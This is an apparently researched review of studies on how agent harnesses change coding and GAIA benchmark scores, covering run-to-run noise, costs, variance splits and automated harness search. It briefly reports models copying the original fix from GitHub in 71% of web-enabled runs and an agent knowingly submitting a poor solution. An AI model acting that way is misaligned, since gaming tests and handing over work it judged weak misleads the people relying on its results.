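Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs with the same settings. They used nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, split into the 45 hardest tasks and 445 others. On the hard set, a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs with the same settings. Switching the harness also changed 13% of outcomes, and switching the model changed 26%.

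Most of these changes cancel out in the total score. If a share f of n tasks changes outcome between two runs, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

√(f/n)

When two runs differ on 13% of 45 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.4 percentage points. On the larger set of 445 tasks, where reruns with one model changed 6% to 8% of outcomes, it is about 1.3 points. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference four times in five.

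Four of the models also attempted the larger set. Where the table has two scores, they come from two identical runs:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

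Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

The DeepSeek column shows how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference within that run. The second run alone would have looked like evidence of a harness effect.

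OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is too large to attribute to chance. When a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076), which suggests the limit was at least part of the problem.

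OpenCode scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. This 14-point lead was the largest difference among 21 comparisons, so luck probably contributed. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart.

All these agents worked offline. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so a comparison of harnesses with different web tools could easily have measured which harness made it easiest to copy the fix.

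### Similar scores at different prices

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent completes it half the time. METR usually measures this with two general-purpose harnesses, and some readers suspected that the model developers' own products would do much better. In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe harness.

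Triframe does more work before each action. An advisor subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions in parallel, and rater subagents compare the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action.

METR resampled its results many times, a method called the bootstrap, and counted how often each harness did better. Two equally good harnesses should each win about half of the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The first result is nearly a tie and the second favors Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant. The percentages show which harness is more likely to be better, but not by how much.

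METR looked for technical faults that might have lowered the products' scores. It re-scored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the comparison for each product used the METR harness that probably suited its model best.

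Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found similar scores, but at very different costs. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved (tokens per solved task) | MiniMax M2.5: solved (tokens per solved task) |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% (28,000) | 38% (37,000) |
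| OpenHands-SDK | 50% (841,000) | 46% (843,000) |
| OpenCode | 50% (1,148,000) | 46% (1,547,000) |

The largest gap in success rate, 8 points, amounts to only four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. Token use differs about 40-fold, which is far too much to be due to chance.

However, this difference may reflect how tokens are counted rather than a real difference in computation. Goose's total for Qwen 3.6 Plus is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That is hardly enough for an agent that resends its whole history at every step. Goose reports a single total with no breakdown, so that total may leave out repeated input, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely cause.

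Studies that compared costs on a common price list found smaller but still large differences. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive harness cost from 3% more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model. *HarnessTax* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, reports cost differences of up to fivefold across 21 pairings of models and harnesses, while success rates barely changed.

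Liu and Han attribute the cost to the instructions sent with every step, how much of the history the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short instructions, because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance.

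Harnesses with similar scores can fail in different ways. In Vats and Golev's runs, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was broadly the same with both models. A user might reasonably prefer an agent that admits failure to one that hands over a wrong answer, even if both solve the same number of tasks.

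### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. Starace, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each in three harnesses:

- **ReAct** was the default GAIA agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software.
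- **Planner-Actor-Rater** gave a planner, an actor and a rater a shared record of the task. The actor carried out the plan with tools, and the rater either accepted the answer or sent the work back.
- **Planner-then-Executor** had the model write a plan without using tools, then gave the plan to a fresh run of the same model to carry out.

The table covers the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2. Figures in parentheses leave out attempts that ended because of a software fault:

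| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, from 55.8% to 83.7%, depends on how Starace counts attempts that ended because of a software fault. Midway through the study, Anthropic's web-fetching tool began to return an error code that the company's own software library didn't recognize. This ended 314 attempts by Claude models, all in the two planning harnesses. The gap is 28 points (95% interval 21 to 36) if those attempts are left out and 14 points (7 to 22) if they count as failures.

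Leaving out the affected attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. But the fault occurred after the harness had dropped web addresses from a long context, so these attempts were probably on harder questions than average. The true gap is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points.

The three harnesses also had different tools, although Starace had planned to give them the same set. The ReAct agent had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

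The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them gives the cleanest result in the study. Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference between the two. Haiku scored 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater (95% interval 12 to 29), while Gemini scored 11 points higher with Planner-then-Executor (4 to 19). The way a harness organizes the work can therefore change scores substantially by itself, but in this study it did so for only two of the five models, and in opposite directions.

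Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the registered plan had it on. A written plan may give a model some of the same benefit as reasoning, so the planning harnesses might have gained less with reasoning on. Liu and Han found some evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the harness. Switching it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered mini-SWE-agent's score by 11 points, which is only five of the 45 hard tasks, and slightly raised the other two harnesses' scores.

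Extra computation is a less likely explanation for the planning harnesses' gains. On Level 2 questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while the two planning harnesses averaged 9 and 6 calls and about 3,000 tokens. The results also didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

### Splitting the variance between model and harness

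Zhang and colleagues, who argue that scores mean little without details of the harness, ask a broader question: does the choice of model or the choice of harness matter more? Suppose researchers test several models in several harnesses and arrange the scores B(M, H) in a grid. The variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread, splits into three parts:

total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the harness averages + interaction

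A model's average is its mean score over all the harnesses, and a harness's average is its mean over all the models. The interaction is the variation in scores that these averages don't account for. If it were zero, switching from one harness to another would change every model's score by the same amount, and every harness would rank the models in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their minimal harness kept the full history and had no retries or checks. The improved version shortened the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full version added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs, and variances are in squared percentage points:

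| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| **Variance across harnesses** | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 and the variance across models averages 2.37, which gives the paper's headline ratio of 7.8. But both averages include the interaction between harness and model. With the interaction separated out, the harness accounts for 16.67 of the total variance (88%), the interaction for 1.81 (9%) and the model for 0.56 (3%).

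Each harness upgrade raised every model's score in both runs, for total gains of 8.5 to 13 points. But the ratio between the variance across harnesses and the variance across models depends heavily on which models and harnesses are included. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they had nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the variance between them was almost bound to be small. If a weaker model replaced Kimi K2.6 and scored 20 points lower in every harness, the variance across harnesses would stay at 18.48, but the variance across models would rise to about 104, more than five times the variance across harnesses.

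The ratio also depends on which harnesses are included, and it falls from 7.8 to 3.3 without the deliberately basic minimal version. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of comparable ability. The restriction to comparable models accounts for much of the result, though, because models count as comparable when their scores are close.

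By contrast, scores varied more across models than across harnesses on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a wider range of models. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Twelve scores tend to span a wider range than five even if nothing else differs, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

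Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap ranks when the harness changes. This happened in six of nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 58.5% in the improved harness and Kimi K2.6 scored 59.0%. One more success for GPT-5.4 would have tied the two models and removed two of the reversals.

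The noise is probably larger than the differences within each pair of runs, none of which exceeded one point. If 7% of outcomes changed between runs, as in Liu and Han's reruns on the larger task set, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about two points.

These harnesses may also have held the models back. Liu and Han's results imply that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, scored about 67% on nearly the whole benchmark with only mini-SWE-agent and a command line, while GPT-5.4 reached only 63.5% in the full harness. Zhang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. In their logs, agents in the minimal harness often ran out of steps after finding a plausible fix. Some of the gain from the better harnesses may therefore come from using limited steps and tokens more carefully.

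### Why some gaps are so large

The largest gaps come from less detailed sources. Zhang and colleagues quote results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models across nine benchmarks. On a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent but only 34% in HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

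ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026) describes a comparison of ten harnesses on SWE-bench Pro in which GLM-5.2's score ranged from 23.2% to 52.4%, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B's from 15.2% to 36.0%. The harness rankings for the two models were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The article is an AI-generated summary of a blog post and doesn't name the original study, so these figures deserve less weight than the others here. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports similar gaps of 28 to 44 points between the best and worst of six harnesses on 100 tasks, depending on the model.

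The gap between the best and worst harness is always positive, and it tends to grow as researchers add more harnesses. If every harness were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of σ, the expected gap would be about 1.7σ with three harnesses, 2.5σ with six and 3.1σ with ten. On 100 tasks with the 13% rate of changed outcomes, σ is about 2.5 points, so the expected gap among six equally good harnesses is roughly six points. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the gaps in *Pairing Matters*.

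On small benchmarks, harness effects can be hard to distinguish from chance. *Zero2Repo* (2026) asks agents to build 17 software projects from scratch and reports that changing the harness reduced the number of projects solved from 15 to 12 for GPT-6 Astra and from 14 to 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each drop is 18 percentage points, but each agent attempted each project only once. Even if the two harnesses disagreed only on those three projects, one harness or the other would win all three by chance a quarter of the time.

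Some harnesses barely work with the model or the benchmark. According to Liu and Han, one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) scored 19.1% with a minimal version of the adapter that connects it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full version. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measures how often each pairing of model and harness runs properly. Depending on the harness, the rate for Kimi K2.7 was about 20 points higher or lower than the model's and harness's averages would predict. The gain from repairing a faulty setup is poor evidence of how much a good harness could be improved.

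A harness may also suit some models better than others. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 in OpenAI's own Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in the coding agent Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. Training is a plausible reason, as Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without this training varied much less.

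But developers' own harnesses don't always have an advantage. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared them with a neutral harness, deepagents, on 80 private tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Both differences are well within the noise. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested eight models in two harnesses on accounting work, and only Grok 4.5's gain of 7.5 points remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

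Arjmandi's average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from code repositories but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. Still, a poor match between harness and task is a natural explanation for some of the large gaps, including those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a harness designed for fixing repositories was compared with a general-purpose one.

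The harness matters more when budgets are tight. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested two configurations of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a context window of 20,480 tokens. The better configuration solved 72 tasks and the other solved 43, but with a wide window their results were close. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern across four models and 176 matched settings. Context management helped more as the window shrank, mostly because it kept attempts from running out of space. Time limits matter too, since 22 of the 81 runs they cut off in Arjmandi's study had already produced a working fix.

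Commercial products are usually built for people who check on the work, but in a benchmark the agent works alone. METR observed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do something more, such as saving its changes, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan and realized only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway, although a person watching might have told it to start again. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could moderately improve both products.

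### One harness, several harnesses, or disclosure?

If developers test their models in different harnesses, readers can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. One solution is a locked harness, which all models must use. SWE-bench Pro has one, and Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. Liu and Han's results support that choice for ordinary bug fixes, since mini-SWE-agent did about as well on average as a far more elaborate product. A locked harness also requires only one set of runs per model.

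But the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search subagent to SWE-bench Pro's standard setup reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, though it raised scores by only about two points. The harness's tools may also suit some models better than others.

Even tests without an agent loop have no obviously neutral settings. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the prompt format and scoring rules of a conventional question-and-answer test. Four models ranked first across 26 reasonable configurations, and which of the two most frequent winners came first depended mainly on the prompt template.

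A factorial comparison tests every model in every harness, which lets researchers separate the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction. The smallest such comparison uses two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three grid cost about $216, but a convincing one would need more tasks or repeated runs. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single comparison. On 100 tasks with 13% of outcomes changing between runs, the interaction's standard error is about 5 points, so a study with two runs per cell would still miss most interactions of the size found in this grid.

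The average over several harnesses also measures something different from the best score. A buyer who has already settled on Claude Code needs to know how each model performs there, while someone estimating latent ability needs the highest legitimate score in the grid. That score is partly luck, so it should be reported with a rerun of the combination that produced it.

Zhang and colleagues accept both kinds of comparison, but want every published score to come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the harness in seven layers:

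| Layer | What the card describes | Example from the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment and limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Available tools and error messages | Only tools relevant to the task |
| Context | Size limit, summaries and retrieval | 32,000 tokens, with summaries of older steps |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping and rollback | Up to three retries |
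| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs and the last ten states |
| Verification | Tests and self-checks | Self-checks and validation of all output |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The card takes little effort to fill in and lets other researchers try to replicate the result. It would also help readers of public leaderboards, which often mix harnesses. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzed 254 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically reliable difference within any of the 29 neighboring pairs near the top, so those ranks are very weak evidence for choosing a model.

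But two cards can show only how two harnesses differ, not how much each difference contributes to the scores. They also don't stop a developer from trying many harnesses and publishing the best result, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Cards go out of date quickly, too. Liu and Han cite a study which found that popular harnesses had more than two releases a day, so a useful card would also have to give the exact version.

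## Do stronger models still gain from a harness, and can they build their own?

Developers release new models so often that most published harness comparisons describe models that users have already replaced. McAteer expects harnesses to matter less over time. Developers train a model inside its harness, the model learns to do part of the harness's job, and engineers delete that part. The cycle then repeats with the next thing the model can't do. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working across several context windows through compaction. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt, which fits the same pattern. McAteer suggests that memory, tool selection and the coordination of subagents could be next, but expects permissions to stay in the harness, because they can't limit a model that controls them.

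Another view is that harnesses change but remain necessary. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review prompts and harnesses written for earlier Claude models, but it also describes new behaviours that call for new instructions. Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, especially when developers set it to think less, and it sometimes starts more subagents than a task needs. The Fermat project also still relied on tools, since it replaced its specialised platform with general ones.

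Results on ARC-AGI-3 support both views. In this benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, an agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. It is scored out of 100 for completing levels and loses credit if it uses more actions than people do. According to McAteer, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 when OpenAI retained the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) report in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that harnesses developed with human guidance raised the same model's score to 100 on the public games. But they also list the newer GPT-6 Astra at 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple harness that preserves its reasoning. A more elaborate harness could add at most 0.1 points to that score, although Astra's simple harness still had one of the two features that had helped Sol.

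### METR's comparison in 2024

In March 2024, METR compared the effects of training and harness design on models that are now very old. The 195 test tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs and GAIA questions. METR first kept a basic harness, with only Bash and Python as tools, and changed the version of GPT-4. The raw pretrained model completed 5% of tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%. METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

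METR then kept the June version and improved the harness. It switched to OpenAI's format for tool calls and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the final harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model chose among them. This agent completed 38% of tasks, a gain of 8 points that wasn't statistically significant. METR had also trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings, so the gain doesn't come from software alone.

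The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the pretrained model. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. But two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a poor harness could still limit a trained model's performance.

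### Native and generic harnesses

A more recent comparison uses data from Ramp, a financial software company that ran coding agents both in their makers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only bash. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results for 13 models with a general index of model ability from Artificial Analysis. These models had the best and worst results in the generic harness:

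| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Stronger models tended to lose fewer points, but the relationship is weak. The ability index accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses between models (R² = 0.304). Terra and Muse Wonder, for example, have almost the same index, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8. The relationship also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and even that p-value may overstate the evidence, since models from the same company aren't independent data points.

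Training is a plausible reason for that difference. Let M₀ be a model before its maker trains it in the native harness N, M₁ the same model afterwards, and G a generic harness. The native harness's advantage is then

B(M₁, N) − B(M₁, G) = [B(M₀, N) − B(M₀, G)] + [(B(M₁, N) − B(M₀, N)) − (B(M₁, G) − B(M₀, G))]

The first bracket on the right is the advantage the harness had before training, and the second is how much more training helped in N than in G. Ramp's data give only the total. Terra's loss could mean that OpenAI's harness is better designed than a plain command line, or that Terra learned habits, such as a particular edit format, that are useful only in OpenAI's harness. Opus 5.5 may have done well in the generic harness because it is a strong model or because its training carried over well.

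A developer could separate the two effects by training copies of one model in different harnesses and testing every copy in all of them. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) instead trains a small model to edit its harness and solve tasks in the same process, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

### Which models gain most?

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) compares six models that all started with the same harness. As each agent worked through a series of tasks, another model, the "evolver", read the records and updated the harness. On two benchmarks it could only write skills, the procedures an agent looks up when needed. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of real software tools, it could also edit prompts and stored notes. The table gives each model's starting score and its gain in percentage points with the best of three evolvers:

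| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% (+4.4) | 0.0% (+5.8) | 3.6% (+1.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% (+19.3) | 4.7% (+1.1) | 25.0% (+4.3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% (+15.8) | 0.0% (+7.0) | 28.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% (+2.4) | 5.8% (+15.1) | 42.4% (+3.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% (+2.8) | 24.4% (+3.5) | 54.0% (+3.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% (+2.6) | 25.6% (+5.8) | 61.0% (+3.6) |

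Models in the middle of the range gained most, although which models those were depended on the benchmark. Each task's score came from the harness as it was before the evolver saw that task, so the evolver couldn't raise the score by memorising answers. However, every figure is somewhat too high because it is the best of three gains.

Strong models also have fewer failures left to fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness reduced failures by about 24% for Qwen3-235B and 10% for Opus 4.6, so the mid-tier model still benefited more. The Opus figure may understate the harness's effect, since faulty tests make some of the remaining tasks impossible to pass. On MCP-Atlas, failures fell by between 9% and 10% for both GPT-OSS-120B and Opus, so the mid-tier model's larger gain in score there may reflect how much room each model had to improve.

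Weak models gained little for a different reason. On SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use written procedures called skills, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When Qwen loaded a skill, it followed the instructions only 14% of the time, according to a judge model, compared with 76% for Opus. In one run, Qwen treated a skill as a finished script and stopped when the first attempt failed, ignoring the alternatives the skill listed.

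*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) similarly concludes that on short, self-contained problems, extra structure mainly makes up for gaps in weaker models. But Starace's GAIA results didn't support the prediction that stronger models depend less on the harness.

Writing a useful update seems to require much less ability than using one. When seven models were each tested as the writer of updates, the average gains from the best and worst differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. For one data-processing task that an Opus agent had failed, these two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill enabled the agent to solve it.

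### Automated harness search

If models can write useful updates, a program can run the whole process of harness design:

1. Run the agent on a set of development tasks and save the full record of each attempt.
2. Have a model read the failures and look for a common cause, such as a missing output file.
3. Have it propose an edit to the harness, such as an instruction to create the file early.
4. Run the edited harness on the tasks again. Keep the edit if it passes a regression test, which checks that the agent can still do what it could do before.
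5. Repeat from step 1 with the new harness.

This search looks for the harness with the highest B(M, H), the quantity that defines latent ability. It can measure B(M, H) only on its development tasks, so it needs a final test on held-out tasks.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes an early version, in which GPT-4 wrote new agents as short Python programs that ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could see an archive of earlier designs and their scores, and had to review each new idea twice for novelty before testing it. On one set of logic puzzles, the search ran for 25 rounds using 20 questions, with 60 others held out for the final test. The best design had GPT-3.5 generate several answers, refine them using feedback from simulated experts, and combine the best ones. It scored higher than five designs by people. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025)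 describes the method shared by this and several later systems as sample, evaluate and iterate.

Later systems edit much more of the harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code a folder containing the code, scores and complete records of every earlier candidate. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. On a text-classification task, the median candidate scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read the complete records and 34.9% when it saw scores and summaries instead.

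Two of Meta-Harness's tests used held-out tasks. Its text-classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method. In mathematics, Meta-Harness designed a way to look up similar solved problems, which raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8% on 200 new Olympiad-level problems. A standard search method reached 37.5%, only 1.3 points lower.

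Lee and colleagues used the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks to search for a harness and to score the final one, because they considered the benchmark too small and expensive to split. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the harness they found, compared with 74.7% in one of the two harnesses the search started from.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, report a larger gain on that benchmark, from 69.7% to 77.0%. They started with a single shell tool and had GPT-5.4 revise the harness ten times over about 32 hours. Each time it made an edit, the model had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break, and those predictions were checked in the next round.

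Lin and colleagues also put four parts of the final harness into the original harness, one at a time. The long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the complete harness's gain of 7.3. Several parts prompted the agent to check its work, so combining them wasted steps on repeated checks.

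The final harness also helped other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 at two other reasoning settings. But these tests used the same 89 tasks, so they don't show that the harness would help on new ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, and used 12% fewer tokens.

Some of the 7.3 points may also be luck. Suppose that none of the ten revisions had any effect and that 13% of outcomes changed between identical runs, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks. With two attempts per task, the best of the ten scores would still be about three points above the true average.

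### The same method on new tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. They used 45 tasks to search for harnesses, 10 to choose the best one and 34 for the final test. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, for an average change of zero.

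This result doesn't rule out a true gain of four or five points, because at the same 13% rate, random variation between runs gives the average change a standard error of about 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues also ran a shorter search, with up to five harnesses and one attempt per task in each round. They disabled an agent that looked for ideas in public coding tools, because it could have imported harnesses already tuned for this benchmark.

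Wang and colleagues then asked whether more attempts would have been a better use of the computation. The comparison allowed five attempts and no access to the tests. The original harness scored 68.2% on average across the three models. Having the model choose the best of five attempts raised this to 72.3%, while five rounds of harness revision produced 67.4%. Searching for a better harness can still take less computation per task than repeated attempts if thousands of later tasks use the result, but only if the improvement carries over to new tasks.

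### Self-Harness

Meta-Harness used a strong model to design harnesses for other models. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model revise its own harness. (This is not the Zhang group that proposed the Harness Card.) *Self-Harness* tested three open-weight models on three benchmarks, starting with a short prompt and basic file and shell tools.

The tasks for each benchmark were split into two groups. The model saw a summary of its failures on the first group only, with failures sorted by the final error, the behaviour behind it and how one led to the other. It then proposed several small edits, each aimed at a different problem. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the number of successes on the first and second groups. The program accepted an edit only if

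Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them was positive

An edit that gained five successes in the first group and lost one in the second would therefore fail. If several edits passed, the program combined them for the next round.

MiniMax M2.5 kept three edits on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One added an instruction to create a first version of the required output as early as possible. Another corrected the format the agent used for images, and the third interrupted long runs after 50 tool results with an instruction to take the smallest remaining step. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and save the result. With the original harness, it kept exploring and never wrote the answer file, while with the edited harness it wrote the file and read it back.

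Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needed different changes. In one run, it wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, and deleted it. After such errors, the new harness sent the agent a reminder to create any missing file immediately, and the agent then finished the task.

All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both groups. These are the scores for the second group:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld (tasks across several apps) |
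|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call the second group "held-out", but they used its scores to help decide which edits to keep, so it isn't held out in the usual sense. The consistency of the results is also less impressive because the acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers the measured score on either group. A series of accepted edits will therefore almost always appear to improve both.

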